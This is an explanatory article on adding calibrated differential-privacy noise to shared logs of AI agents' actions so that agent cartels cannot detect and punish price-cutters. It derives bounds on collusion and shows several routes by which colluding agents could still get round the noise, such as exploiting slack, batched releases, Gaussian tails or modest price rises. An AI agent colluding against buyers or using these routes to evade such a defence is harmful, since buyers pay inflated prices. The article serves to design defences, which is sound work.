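# Adding calibrated noise to shared agent records to prevent collusion

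## What shared agent records make possible

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks, such as booking, buying, selling and hiring other programs, with little human supervision. Agents with different owners often have no information about one another. A shared log can provide it by recording agents' past actions where other agents can read them. An agent looking for a supplier can check which suppliers delivered what they promised. But agents that have secretly agreed to keep prices high can also check which of them has been selling below the agreed price.

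The second use harms everyone who buys from the group. One possible defence is for the operator to add calibrated noise to the log, replacing some true entries with false ones at random, at a rate it chooses and announces. The operator hopes to make the log too unreliable to sustain a cartel but keep it reliable enough to support reputations. Nobody appears to have tried this on the records of working agents. The arguments for and against it come from theorems about repeated games, calculations based on those theorems, and experiments with people and learning programs in related settings.

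Something close to a shared log already exists. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a public registry through which agents from different organisations could find and judge one another without prior trust. The registry went live in January 2026 on Ethereum, a public blockchain, which is a ledger shared by many computers that no single party can quietly rewrite. Clients can post a score for an agent and label what it measures, such as uptime or success rate. Owners cannot rate their own agents, and clients can mark their scores as withdrawn but cannot delete them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents and over 150,000 feedback records on three blockchains by mid-May 2026.

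These are ratings rather than plain logs of action, and they are poor ones. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of manipulating a reputation at 5.5 US cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on the other two chains. Depending on the chain, between 59% and 91% of reviewers behaved like Sybils, meaning many identities controlled by one party. *AgentValve* (2026), a scheme for authorising payments between agents, cites a further finding that more than 98% of the feedback records have neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. Somebody chooses errors of this kind, as when a seller buys praise to improve their own record. Calibrated noise differs because the operator flips entries at a published rate without favouring anyone, and a reader who knows the rate can correct for it on average.

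### Two readers of the same log

Honest traders have long had reason to want records of how others behaved. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, argued that a good reputation can hold traders to their word even if any two of them seldom meet, provided that members of the community know how others have behaved. Perfect knowledge would cost too much in a large community, and they presented the private judges of medieval commerce as an institution that needed far less information. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) dispute the history. In their survey, the evidence on the Champagne fairs and similar cases does not show private institutions successfully replacing public authority. Their objection does not affect the logical point that a trader who will never meet the same partner again has something to lose from cheating only if later partners can find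 out.

Language models respond to such records, though less than theory would suggest. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models from 2024 or 2025 in four games in which each player gains by cheating but all lose when everyone cheats. On a scale from 0 (everyone cheats) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.07 in single meetings and 0.59 when the same partners met repeatedly and could see the last three rounds. They averaged 0.32 when they met a new partner every round and could see that partner's recent actions, the arrangement closest to a shared log. When they also had information about the partner's earlier partners, the average was 0.23, although that difference is smaller than the reported uncertainty. The models cheated 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had just cheated. Yet they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with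 one who had no history, so they used the record more readily to punish than to reward.

A cartel needs a record of its members' sales so that it can punish those who cheat. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, started from the fact that a member of a price agreement earns more by secretly breaking it than by keeping it. Somebody must therefore enforce the agreement, which for Stigler mainly means detecting price cuts, because once the other members see a cut they match it and it wins no more business. A cartel that detects cuts slowly and incompletely has to settle for prices not much above the competitive level. Some cartels even inspected their members' accounts, but this gave only limited assurance. Stigler called sealed government bids "the ideal instrument" for detection, because officials open them in public and disclose each bidder's name and price. He predicted that collusion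 would always work better against buyers who report truthfully and fully the prices that sellers offer them. An exact log of agents' sales would have the same effect as every buyer reporting this way.

Without such a record, the members have to reason from circumstantial evidence, and the amount of it matters a great deal. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) illustrates this with a game of dice. A player who should lose about 15 rounds in 50 loses 20 and begins to wonder about the die. Losing 400 rounds in 1,000 is the same proportion but far stronger evidence. If the chance of losing a round is 30%, 20 losses in 50 is about one and a half standard deviations above the expected number, and 400 in 1,000 is nearly seven. Readers of a blurred log are in the same position, so noise that hides a single action well may still let them detect a long run of similar actions.

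### Patience and the price of cheating

Game theorists describe both readers with one model, the repeated game. The same players face the same situation round after round, and each can base its next action on earlier rounds. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now, and a payoff of 1 in every round forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10. One can also read δ as the chance that there will be another round. Tewolde and colleagues used δ this way in their games, where a biased coin continued play with probability 0.8.

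Take two agents, A and B, who each decide in every round whether to cooperate or to cheat. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 1 |
| A cheats | 1, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A earns more by cheating whatever B does (1 against 0.8, or 0.4 against 0), and the same holds for B, so in a single meeting both cheat and earn 0.4, though both would have preferred 0.8. The later argument relies mostly on two differences between these payoffs. The deviation gain, g, is the extra amount a player earns in one period by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it, here 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The collusive surplus, π, is the extra amount each member earns per period under the agreement compared with having none, here 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The term "collusive surplus" comes from cartels, but honest partners earn the same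 surplus.

Now let the agents meet indefinitely with an exact log, and let both follow the simplest threat, which theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until anyone cheats, then cheat for ever. An agent that cheats gains g at once and loses π in every later round, a loss worth δπ/(1 − δ) today. Cooperation holds when

g ≤ δπ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ g/(g + π).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 0.2/0.6, or one third, so even rather impatient agents can keep the agreement. At δ = 0.9, an agent that cheats gains 0.2 and loses 3.6, eighteen times as much, and the noise has to overcome that margin. If the log sometimes missed cheating but never accused an innocent agent, a one-in-eighteen chance of discovery would be enough to deter it. The noise would therefore have to hide more than seventeen of every eighteen acts of cheating before a cartel this patient broke down.

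Grim trigger with full cooperation is only one of very many agreements the agents could sustain. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, informally state the folk theorem, which says that patient enough players can sustain any payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Here that minimum is 0.4, so even a lopsided agreement can work. For example, the agents could agree that both cooperate in two rounds out of three, and that in the third A cheats while B cooperates. A would average about 0.87 and B about 0.53, which B would accept because it would otherwise get 0.4.

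Pai and colleagues point out that one can read the theorem with hope or alarm, since the reasoning that makes cooperation possible also makes bad outcomes stable. The theorem also doesn't predict which agreement will arise. Tewolde and colleagues prove a version for repeated play and for reputation systems with sufficiently full histories. They note that everyone cheating unconditionally remains an equilibrium in their games too, so a log makes cooperation enforceable but doesn't guarantee it.

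### One table, two stories

A and B can be two sellers or two partners who exchange work, and the payoffs and the threshold of one third are the same in both cases. For sellers, cooperating means holding the agreed high price, and cheating means undercutting it. A seller that undercuts alone takes most of the business and earns 1, while the other earns nothing. If both undercut, open competition leaves each with 0.4. For partners, cooperating means delivering the promised work, and cheating means taking the other's work and handing over something worthless.

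The sellers' agreement harms their customers, while the partners' agreement need not harm anyone else. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes collusion as, generally, secretive cooperation between parties at the expense of others, and cites early evidence that pricing algorithms sometimes learn to collude. Collusion is often secret and illegal, but it is unwanted because it harms third parties.

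This is a problem for any defence that works through the log alone. If the sellers and the partners have the same payoffs, patience and blurred record, every agreement open to one pair is open to the other, so noise that breaks the cartel also breaks the partnership. Noise can then affect the two pairs differently only through something the table leaves out. For instance, cartel members may have to punish one another with a price war, while a disappointed client can hire somebody else. Real cartels and partnerships may also differ in g, π or δ, but those differences won't necessarily make the cartel easier to break than the partnership.

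### Price wars without cheating

When the operator adds noise to the log, the agents see a noisy signal of one another's actions instead of the exact record. Game theorists call this imperfect public monitoring if all players see the same signal. According to Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, a key prediction of the theory is that patient players can still sustain collusion with a simple strategy that reverts to non-cooperation after certain signals.

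Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how a cartel of this kind operates. Their firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which falls when a member overproduces but also when demand is weak. They agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each firm sells its restricted share. When the price drops below it, all of them return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, then resume the agreement. This price war punishes every member after a bad signal. Overproducing makes a war more likely, and the expected loss from that risk is at least as large as the extra profit, so no firm cheats. Wars still break out when demand is weak enough, even though every firm knows that nobody has cheated. If the firms ignored low prices for that reason, they would have an incentive to overproduce.

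Green and Porter give an example in which a trade association keeps a shared record and sends its members weekly price data. Each week has a 2.5% chance of triggering a price war that lasts ten weeks, so the cartel has about one war a year and spends a fifth of its time at war. If the two sellers in the table spent a fifth of their rounds at 0.4 and the rest at 0.8, they would average 0.72. False alarms at that rate would therefore leave them four fifths of their surplus.

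Green and Porter also say that their account does not apply to industries whose transactions are few and publicly announced. An exact agent log comes close to that excluded case, since its readers can see a breach directly. Deliberate noise would put the agents in the situation Green and Porter describe, with the operator's random draws in place of fluctuating demand. One important difference is that Green and Porter's firms watch a single market price and cannot isolate a suspect, so punishment also hurts firms that did not cheat, whereas a log has a separate entry for each agent. In a cartel of three or more, the others might therefore punish only the member whose record looks bad and avoid the losses of punishing everyone.

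Adding noise to the log works as a defence only if the amount needed to prevent collusion is less than the amount that would stop clients from telling a reliable supplier from an unreliable one. Pai and colleagues note that folk theorems hold in almost all models of repeated games, including those with imperfect monitoring, so sufficiently patient agents may still collude despite a moderate amount of noise. Their own theorem holds the agents' patience fixed and varies the noise, which the operator can control, unlike patience. They measure the noise by differential privacy, a limit on how far one agent's action can change the probability of anything that readers see, and they prove that under a strict enough limit the players can do little more than they would in a single round.

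## How differential privacy measures what a record reveals

Computer scientists defined differential privacy in 2006 to protect people whose details are in a database. A hospital may want to publish how many of its patients smoke without revealing whether any particular patient does. If it adds a random error to the count, nobody can confidently infer one patient's answer from the published figure. Differential privacy measures the strength of that protection by how tightly it limits the published result's dependence on any one person. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, stress that it is a definition and not an algorithm, so many ways of adding noise can satisfy it. Pai and colleagues apply the definition to players' actions instead of personal details.

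### The definition

Let a stand for everything the agents did in a round, and let a′ be the same except for one protected item, such as one seller's price. Let E be any set of outputs the log might show, and write P_a(E) for the probability that the output falls in E when the agents did a. A release is (ε, γ)-differentially private if, for every such pair a and a′ and every set E,

P_a(E) ≤ e^ε × P_a′(E) + γ.

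Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, give the definition in this form for databases and call the slack δ. Pai and colleagues call it γ and use δ for the discount factor. Either version of events can be *a*, so the limit applies in both directions.

When γ = 0, changing one action can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε. At ε = 0, the output does not depend on the action. For small ε, the factor is close to 1 + ε, so ε = 0.04 allows the probability of any output to change by about 4% relative to its original value, for example from 10% to about 10.4%.

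The slack γ allows rare outputs that break this limit. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this slack can permit a complete failure of privacy. If γ is larger than 1/n, a release can pick one of n people at random, publish that person's exact data, and still satisfy the definition.

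The same loophole could keep a cartel going. Suppose the log shows everyone's exact prices, marked as exact, in one round in eighteen, chosen at random, and nothing useful in the other rounds. This log has ε = 0 and γ = 1/18. The two patient sellers described earlier could still collude, because they need only a one-in-eighteen chance of catching a cheater when the log never makes an innocent member look guilty. An operator who wants to stop collusion therefore has to keep both ε and γ small.

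### From outputs to accusations

A cartel member reading the log needs some rule for when to accuse a partner of cheating. Whatever the rule is, it comes down to a set E of outputs that trigger an accusation. Putting that set into the definition gives

chance of catching a cheat ≤ e^ε × chance of accusing an innocent member + γ.

Kairouz and colleagues prove that the connection runs both ways. A release satisfies the definition if and only if every possible rule obeys two inequalities:

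false alarm + e^ε × missed cheat ≥ 1 − γ
e^ε × false alarm + missed cheat ≥ 1 − γ

Here "false alarm" is the probability of accusing a member who obeyed, and "missed cheat" is the probability of not accusing one who cheated. Readers can lower one probability only by raising the other.

If γ = 0 and a cartel will tolerate accusing innocent members in 5% of rounds, it can catch at most 5.2% of cheats at ε = 0.04, 7.5% at ε = 0.4, 13.6% at ε = 1 and 36.9% at ε = 2. A cartel that ignored the log and accused members at random in 5% of rounds would catch 5% of cheats, so at ε = 0.04 the log would barely help a cartel catch cheats.

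Roth (2014), in *Using Differential Privacy to Analyze the Equilibria of Repeated Games*, explains why this also limits punishment. Players can base a punishment only on what they see. If one player's deviation hardly changes the probabilities of what the others see, it hardly changes what they do next. The expected loss from cheating is therefore small, even if the threatened punishment is as severe as the game's payoffs allow.

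The cartel cannot get around the bound by using better statistical methods. Kairouz and colleagues show that processing an output further never reveals more about the protected item, and Dwork and Roth note that virtually all the methods they cover hold against adversaries with unlimited computing power. The guarantee would therefore still hold against more capable agents. However, it covers only the release, and a seller that can look up a rival's price on a public website doesn't need the log. Pai and colleagues deal with this by assuming that a player's realised payoff depends only on its own action and the signal, so it learns nothing further about the others from its earnings. They note that in some games no signal meets this condition at a given ε and γ.

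### Randomised response

The simplest way to add noise to a yes/no entry, such as whether a seller kept to a price or a supplier delivered, is randomised response. The operator publishes the true entry with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite otherwise. An agent that cheats is then exactly e^ε times as likely to receive a bad entry as one that obeys, which is the largest ratio that differential privacy permits for that ε when γ = 0.

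The table shows the result for four values of ε. The last column is for a reader who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent cheated and then sees a bad entry. All the figures come from the formula, not from measurements on a working log.

| ε | e^ε | Chance the entry is true | Chance it is false | Reader's belief after a bad entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 51.0% | 49.0% | 10.4% |
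| 0.4 | 1.49 | 59.9% | 40.1% | 14.2% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 23.2% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 45.1% |

At ε = 0.04, an entry is barely more reliable than a coin toss. Even at ε = 2, where most entries are true, this reader would still think an agent is probably innocent after seeing an entry reporting bad behavior, because innocent agents are much more common.

A reader can correct for the flips with simple arithmetic. At ε = 1, a supplier that delivers nine jobs in ten gets a good entry 68.5% of the time. Subtracting the 26.9% chance of a false entry and dividing by 0.462, the difference between the chances of a true and a false entry, recovers the 90% delivery rate. The division also magnifies random error, by a factor of about 2 at ε = 1 and 50 at ε = 0.04, so the correction becomes useful only after many entries.

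### Adding noise to a total

The operator could also keep the individual entries secret and publish only a noisy total, such as the number of sellers who undercut the usual price last week. The noise needed depends on the total's sensitivity, which is the most the total could change if one protected item changed. If the item is one seller's yes/no entry, a count has sensitivity 1. A total of money spent is much more sensitive because a single transaction could be large.

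The Laplace mechanism adds a random number x whose probability density is proportional to e^(−|x|/b), which peaks at zero and falls off on both sides. The scale b is the sensitivity divided by ε. Changing one item shifts the peak by at most the sensitivity, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, so the mechanism satisfies the definition with γ = 0. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × b, which for a count is 1.4 at ε = 1 and about 35 at ε = 0.04.

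The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from the normal distribution and needs some slack. For ε below 1, a standard deviation of

σ = (sensitivity/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/γ))

is enough. Roth and Pai and colleagues both print this formula without the 2 under the root. That seems to be a slip: at ε = 1 and γ = 0.00001, the smaller noise gives an actual slack of nearly 0.00004. It does not affect their conclusions about how privacy changes as the number of players grows.

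For a single count, Gaussian noise is a poor choice. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.00001, its standard deviation is 4.8, more than three times that of Laplace noise. Gaussian noise is better when the operator publishes many totals at once, because its sensitivity is calculated differently. For Laplace noise, sensitivity is the sum of the changes that one item can cause across all the totals, while for Gaussian noise it is the square root of the sum of their squares. If one item can change each of 1,000 counts by 1, the sensitivity is 1,000 for Laplace noise and about 32 for Gaussian noise. Each count then needs Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 1,400 or Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 150.

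Adding noise to a total distorts it much less than adding noise to each entry. Suppose 1,000 agents each have one yes/no entry and the operator wants ε = 1 for every agent. A reader who adds up randomised responses and corrects the sum estimates the true count with a standard error of up to about 30. Adding Laplace noise to the count instead gives a standard error of 1.4 under the same guarantee. But the total doesn't identify individual agents, so a cartel cannot use it to find out who undercut, and a client cannot use it to choose a supplier.

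### A crowd and three sellers

Near and Darais point out that a count needs the same noise whether it covers 20 people or 20 million, because one person changes it by 1 either way. But if the operator publishes the fraction of n sellers that undercut, one seller changes it by 1/n, so a fixed amount of noise hides each seller better as the market grows.

Adding Laplace noise with a scale of 5 percentage points to that fraction gives ε = 20/n for n sellers. With 500 sellers, ε is 0.04. One seller that starts undercutting moves the fraction by 0.2 percentage points, and if it was equally likely to undercut or not, the best guess about which it did is wrong 49% of the time. With three sellers and the same noise, ε is 6.7. One undercutter moves the fraction from 0 to 33%, and a rule that flags undercutting when the noisy fraction is above one sixth misses it less than 2% of the time and flags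 it falsely less than 2% of the time.

Roth proves the general version for games in which players care only about how many others choose each action. If the noise on the published fractions stays constant, however small it is, ε and γ can both shrink towards zero as players join. This result is more encouraging for large markets than for cartels, which often have few members. Adding players does not help a log that publishes a separate randomised entry for each agent, because each entry depends only on that agent's action and the operator's coin.

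### One action or a whole history

A guarantee also depends on what the operator counts as one protected item. Event-level privacy protects one logged action of an agent, while user-level privacy protects everything that agent has ever done. Near and Darais consider this choice more important than ε in many ways.

In one illustration, a coffee stand sells 632 spiced lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. Event-level privacy hides whether that customer bought one latte more or less. It is not guaranteed to hide whether the customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200, because those totals differ by far more than one purchase. Similarly, it can hide a single electricity meter reading while still revealing that a household runs machines that use a lot of power every day.

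The group rule gives the protection that remains when several items change together. If two records differ in k items, turning one into the other takes k single changes, each of which can multiply the probability of an output by up to e^ε. Together they can multiply it by up to e^(kε), so when γ = 0, the guarantee for k changed items is kε. If a seller undercuts in each of 100 logged sales and the guarantee for a single action is ε = 0.4, the guarantee for all 100 actions together is 40, which is practically no protection.

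The bound describes the worst case, but readers of randomised responses can detect a habit in practice. At ε = 0.4, a seller that never undercuts averages about 40 bad entries in 100, and one that always does averages about 60, each with a standard deviation of about 5. A reader who assumes that sellers with more than 50 bad entries are undercutting misjudges either seller about 2% of the time. At ε = 0.04, the reader needs 10,000 entries for the same accuracy, because dividing ε by ten makes the necessary record a hundred times longer.

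Clients depend more on long records than colluding members do. A member tempted to undercut the others today weighs how much today's entry alone will change what they do, and the guarantee Pai and colleagues use covers one player's action in one period. A client comparing suppliers wants to know their habits, which become clearer as entries accumulate. But a supplier that delivers only because it fears a bad entry also weighs the effect of that single entry, as the tempted member does.

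An operator can provide whole-history privacy by limiting how many entries each agent may have and increasing the noise to match. With 100 entries per agent and a total ε of 1, the group rule gives each entry an ε of 0.01. Each entry would then be true 50.25% of the time, which would provide very little basis for a reputation.

### Repeated releases

The same action can also appear in more than one release, and readers can combine the releases. Under the basic composition rule, k releases that each satisfy (ε, γ) together satisfy (kε, kγ). Near and Darais therefore treat ε as a budget, so ten analyses at ε = 0.1 each use a total of 1.

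This matters even for a log of single entries. If the operator randomly chose whether to flip an entry each time someone looked it up, a reader could look it up 100 times and take the majority answer, which would be wrong only about 2% of the time at ε = 0.4. The operator must therefore draw the noise once for each entry and show everyone the same result.

The basic rule is often too pessimistic, because random evidence points in both directions and partly cancels out. The advanced composition rule accepts a small extra slack γ′ in return for a lower total. With γ = 0 in each release, the total becomes

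kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/γ′)).

For 1,000 releases at ε = 0.04 and γ′ = 0.00001, this gives 7.7, compared with 40 under the basic rule. At ε = 1 the first term alone exceeds k, so the basic rule is better. Kairouz and colleagues found the exact limit and constructed releases that reach it, so improving on it requires further assumptions about the noise. The advanced rule also applies to a history of separately randomised entries, which amount to k releases. In the example of 100 entries and a total ε of 1, it would allow about 0.02 per entry instead of 0.01, and each entry would be true about 50.5% of the time.

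Running totals are a harder case, which Dwork and Roth discuss as continual observation. Suppose the operator updates a count of undercut sales after every sale, for about a million sales, with single-action privacy at ε = 1. The first sale contributes to all million totals. If each total had its own fresh noise, the basic rule would leave a millionth of the budget for each, and the noise would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 million. Adding noise to each sale and summing the noisy values gives a much smaller error, though its standard deviation still grows to about 1,450 by the last total.

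A tree of subtotals reduces the error further. The operator groups the sales into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds noise once to each block's subtotal. Each sale belongs to only 21 blocks, one of each size, so the operator divides the budget among 21 releases instead of a million. Any running total is the sum of at most 20 blocks, so the standard deviation of its noise never exceeds about 133. The total after 13 sales, for instance, combines blocks of 8, 4 and 1. For a record of only about a thousand sales, the tree does no better than summing the noisy sales.

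### Choosing ε in practice

Official guidance gives a rough range for ε but no formula. Near and Darais report a consensus that values of 1 or less give strong protection in most cases. They also report that many real systems use values up to 20, and that experiments show the larger values do not always protect people meaningfully. They call the choice of ε an open question. The final guide by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) replaced their draft in March 2025, and NIST describes the changes as making the language more precise. When the final guide was released, co-author Gary Howarth said there was "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

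Engineers have no formula to follow, so they look at what others have done. Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, say that scattered lists of past choices are becoming de facto benchmarks. They describe a public registry, with more than 30 entries so far, that NIST proposes to host. Such comparisons need care because the same ε gives much weaker protection when it covers a single action than when it covers a whole history.

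These conventions are a poor guide for an operator trying to stop collusion because they reflect judgements about harm to people in a database. A value of 1 counts as cautious in that setting, but it still makes a bad entry 2.7 times as likely for a seller that undercuts as for one that doesn't. Whether that difference is enough to sustain a cartel depends on the deviation gain, the collusive surplus and the members' patience.

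## The noise at which price wars cost more than collusion earns

A price war hurts members who kept to the agreement as much as any who broke it, so a cartel that punishes this way loses profit with every false alarm. As the log gets noisier, the cartel must accept more false alarms to deter cheating equally well, and eventually the wars cost more than the agreement earns. When γ = 0, this happens at ε = ln(1 + g/π), and more patience does not help the cartel. For the two sellers with the payoffs given earlier, this value of ε is 0.405.

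That threshold and the figures below are calculated from the definitions, not measured on working logs. They apply to pure-strategy, strongly symmetric equilibria. In these agreements, nobody randomises between complying and cheating, everyone acts on the public log alone, and all members take the same action after any given record. Green and Porter's price wars fit this description.

### Deriving the bound

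Let v be the highest average surplus per period that an agreement of this kind can give each member. If v is above zero, the best agreement must begin with everyone cooperating, because a first round of cheating earns no surplus and later rounds can't average more than v.

After each signal, the members either carry on as before or do something worse for all of them, such as starting a price war. The punishment attached to a signal is the present value of the resulting loss to each member. It can be zero but never negative, since no continuation beats the best agreement.

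Let F be the expected punishment when everyone obeys, so that F is the cost of false alarms. The best agreement earns π this round and v in every later round, less F. Its total value is v/(1 − δ), so

v/(1 − δ) = π + δv/(1 − δ) − F, which simplifies to v = π − F.

Let D be the expected punishment when one member cheats. Cheating gains g, so the agreement deters it only if

D − F ≥ g.

Under pure ε-privacy, one member's cheating makes any signal at most e^ε times as likely. Since no punishment is negative, D can be at most e^ε × F. Substituting this into the deterrence condition gives (e^ε − 1)F ≥ g, so false alarms must cost at least g/(e^ε − 1) per period. Therefore

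v ≤ π − g/(e^ε − 1).

The discount factor cancels. Patient members can threaten longer price wars, but a longer war increases the loss from a false alarm in the same proportion as the loss from getting caught. The right-hand side reaches zero at the threshold, e^ε = 1 + g/π.

The table applies the bound to the two sellers, with g = 0.2 and π = 0.4.

| ε | Least cost of false alarms | Most surplus left | Share of π | Smallest δ that achieves it |
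|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.407 | none | 0% | none |
| 0.5 | 0.308 | 0.092 | 23% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.116 | 0.284 | 71% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.369 | 92% | 0.42 |

The result is sensitive to ε just above the threshold. When ε rises from 0.4 to 1, this cartel goes from earning none of its surplus to earning most of it, even though an ε of 1 is conventionally considered strong protection for personal data.

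The bound is a special case of the likelihood-ratio formula usually credited to *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991). The formula gives the best symmetric payoff as π − g/(L − 1), where cheating makes the signal that triggers punishment L times as likely. Differential privacy limits L to at most e^ε.

*On the Value of Information Structures in Stochastic Games* (Kim and Obara, 2023) provides an independent check of the bound above. In one of its examples, two players in a prisoner's dilemma see a single signal of whether both cooperated, and the signal is wrong with probability η. With the surplus scaled to 1, the best symmetric payoff for patient players is 1 − ηg/(1 − 2η). Randomised response is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), and substituting this for η gives exactly the same bound. Kim and Obara also show that patient enough players can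 reach this payoff by ending cooperation for ever, with some probability, after a bad signal. The last column of the table uses their condition for how patient the players must be. With an exact log, the same sellers needed a δ of only one third.

### Deciding which records start a war

A log normally has a separate entry for each agent, so the two sellers must decide which pairs of entries will trigger a price war. Suppose ε = 1 and they start a war whenever at least one entry is bad. That happens in 47% of rounds when both obey and 80% when one cheats. Cheating therefore makes a war only 1.7 times as likely, and the cartel can keep at most 31% of its surplus.

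The sellers do better if they start a price war only when both entries are bad. This happens in 7.2% of rounds when both obey and 19.7% when one cheats, a ratio of e, and patient sellers can again keep 71%. The stricter rule starts fewer price wars when nobody has cheated, but it also punishes cheating less often, so it needs a δ of at least 0.85.

Publishing entries in batches would help the cartel further. Pearce and colleagues found that shortening the lag before players receive accumulated information has the same effect as lowering the interest rate when monitoring is perfect, but not when it is imperfect. Suppose the operator releases ten rounds at a time, with one entry per round recording whether both sellers obeyed, and the sellers fight only if all ten entries are bad. A single cheat still multiplies the chance of war by e^ε, so the same expected punishment deters it, but the cartel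 now bears that punishment once every ten rounds instead of every round. At ε = 0.4, where publishing every round leaves them no surplus, extremely patient sellers could keep about 90% of it. They would need a δ of about 0.9999, because ten bad entries in a row are so rare.

### Settling for a smaller price rise

The two sellers have only two actions, but real sellers can choose how far to raise prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) therefore states its condition for collusion separately for each price between the competitive and the monopoly level. This covers cartels that raise prices only modestly, which are harder to stop.

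In an example with two sellers of similar goods and no costs, each sells 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. They would charge 2/3 in competition and 1 if they maximised joint profit. Holding a price of 1 requires an ε above 0.75, but a price of 0.7, which is 5% above the competitive level, requires only an ε above about 0.06. Close to the competitive price, each seller is near its best response, so undercutting gains very little, while a joint price rise still benefits both.

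In this market, no positive ε rules out every price rise, but noise limits how large the rise can be. At ε = 0.405, the bound allows sellers to raise prices by about 15% and capture 31% of the full collusive surplus. At ε = 0.04, it allows them to raise prices by less than 2% and capture 3.5% of the surplus. The threshold of 0.405 therefore applies only to the two-action example, and to choose ε for this market an operator would need to know how g and π change with the agreed price.

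### A rare signal that proves cheating

The bound assumes γ = 0. Suppose instead that the log publishes proof of cheating with probability γ when a member cheats, and otherwise carries no information. Obedient members never trigger this signal, so there are no false alarms and the cartel keeps its whole surplus. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* uses a similar signal, which is always good when both sellers hold the collusive price. In that paper, one bad signal sends the sellers back to competition permanently.

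Cheating gains g and risks a loss of δπ/(1 − δ) with probability γ, so full collusion holds when

γ ≥ (g/π)(1 − δ)/δ.

For the two sellers, this threshold is 1/18 (about 0.056) at δ = 0.9, as before, but it falls to 0.005 at δ = 0.99 and 0.0005 at δ = 0.999. Members who are patient enough can collude however small γ is.

An operator can still stop members of limited patience by keeping both ε and γ low. Consider a permanent war that starts with probability p per round when everyone obeys. The agreement is then worth π/(1 − δ + δp) in total. Cheating raises the chance of war by at most (e^ε − 1)p + γ, so deterrence requires

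g ≤ δ[(e^ε − 1)p + γ]π/(1 − δ + δp).

Rearranging gives

p[g − π(e^ε − 1)] ≤ πγ − g(1 − δ)/δ.

If ε is at or below ln(1 + g/π), the left side cannot be negative. If γ is also below (g/π)(1 − δ)/δ, the right side is negative, so no value of p works. Shorter wars do not help because they only weaken the threat. In the example, ε = 0.4 and γ = 0.001 together rule out any price-war cartel whose members have a δ of 0.99.

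### Why the shape of the noise matters

Suppose the operator publishes a noisy count of how many of the two sellers undercut. With Laplace noise, one more undercutter makes any reading at most e^ε times as likely. With Gaussian noise, that ratio grows without limit as the reading rises, so the cartel can start price wars only after very high readings, which are rare and much more likely if somebody undercut.

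Aoyagi and Fréchette study threshold rules of this kind for signals equal to a true value plus random noise. Such rules suit cases where a higher reading is always stronger evidence for one action, as with Gaussian noise.

The two sellers can earn nothing from collusion under Laplace noise with ε = 0.4, which has a standard deviation of 3.54. The next table shows what they can earn if the operator uses Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation.

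| War starts when the reading exceeds zero by | False alarms per round | Share of π kept | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 44% | 0.983 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 65% | 0.9975 |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.003% | 77% | 0.9999 |

More Gaussian noise raises the patience a cartel needs. For ε = 0.4 and γ = 0.00001, the standard formula gives a standard deviation of about 12. A price-war cartel could then survive only if δ were at least 0.99998, by the inequality above. Gaussian noise can still be an adequate defence, but unlike Laplace noise it gives no guarantee that holds for every level of patience.

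Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) explain why these ratios matter in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*. How strong an incentive a punishment can provide depends on how much cheating changes the likelihood of the signal that triggers it, relative to that signal's likelihood under obedience. They measure how informative a log is by the variance of this relative change across all signals. A price-war cartel depends instead on the most incriminating signal, because patient members can wait for it.

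### More noise and fewer agreements

*The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Kandori, 1992) proves that improving a public signal in Blackwell's sense never shrinks the set of payoffs that players can sustain in pure-strategy equilibria. One signal is better than another in this sense if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second.

Randomised response fits the definition. Flipping a further 28.6% of the entries in a log with ε = 1 produces exactly a log with ε = 0.4. Members with the more accurate log could use a shared random draw to make those flips themselves, then follow any agreement that works with the noisier log. Extra noise therefore cannot give them an agreement they lacked before. Kim and Obara give the formal version, in which the members replace each future payoff with an average of the payoffs that would have followed the noisier signals.

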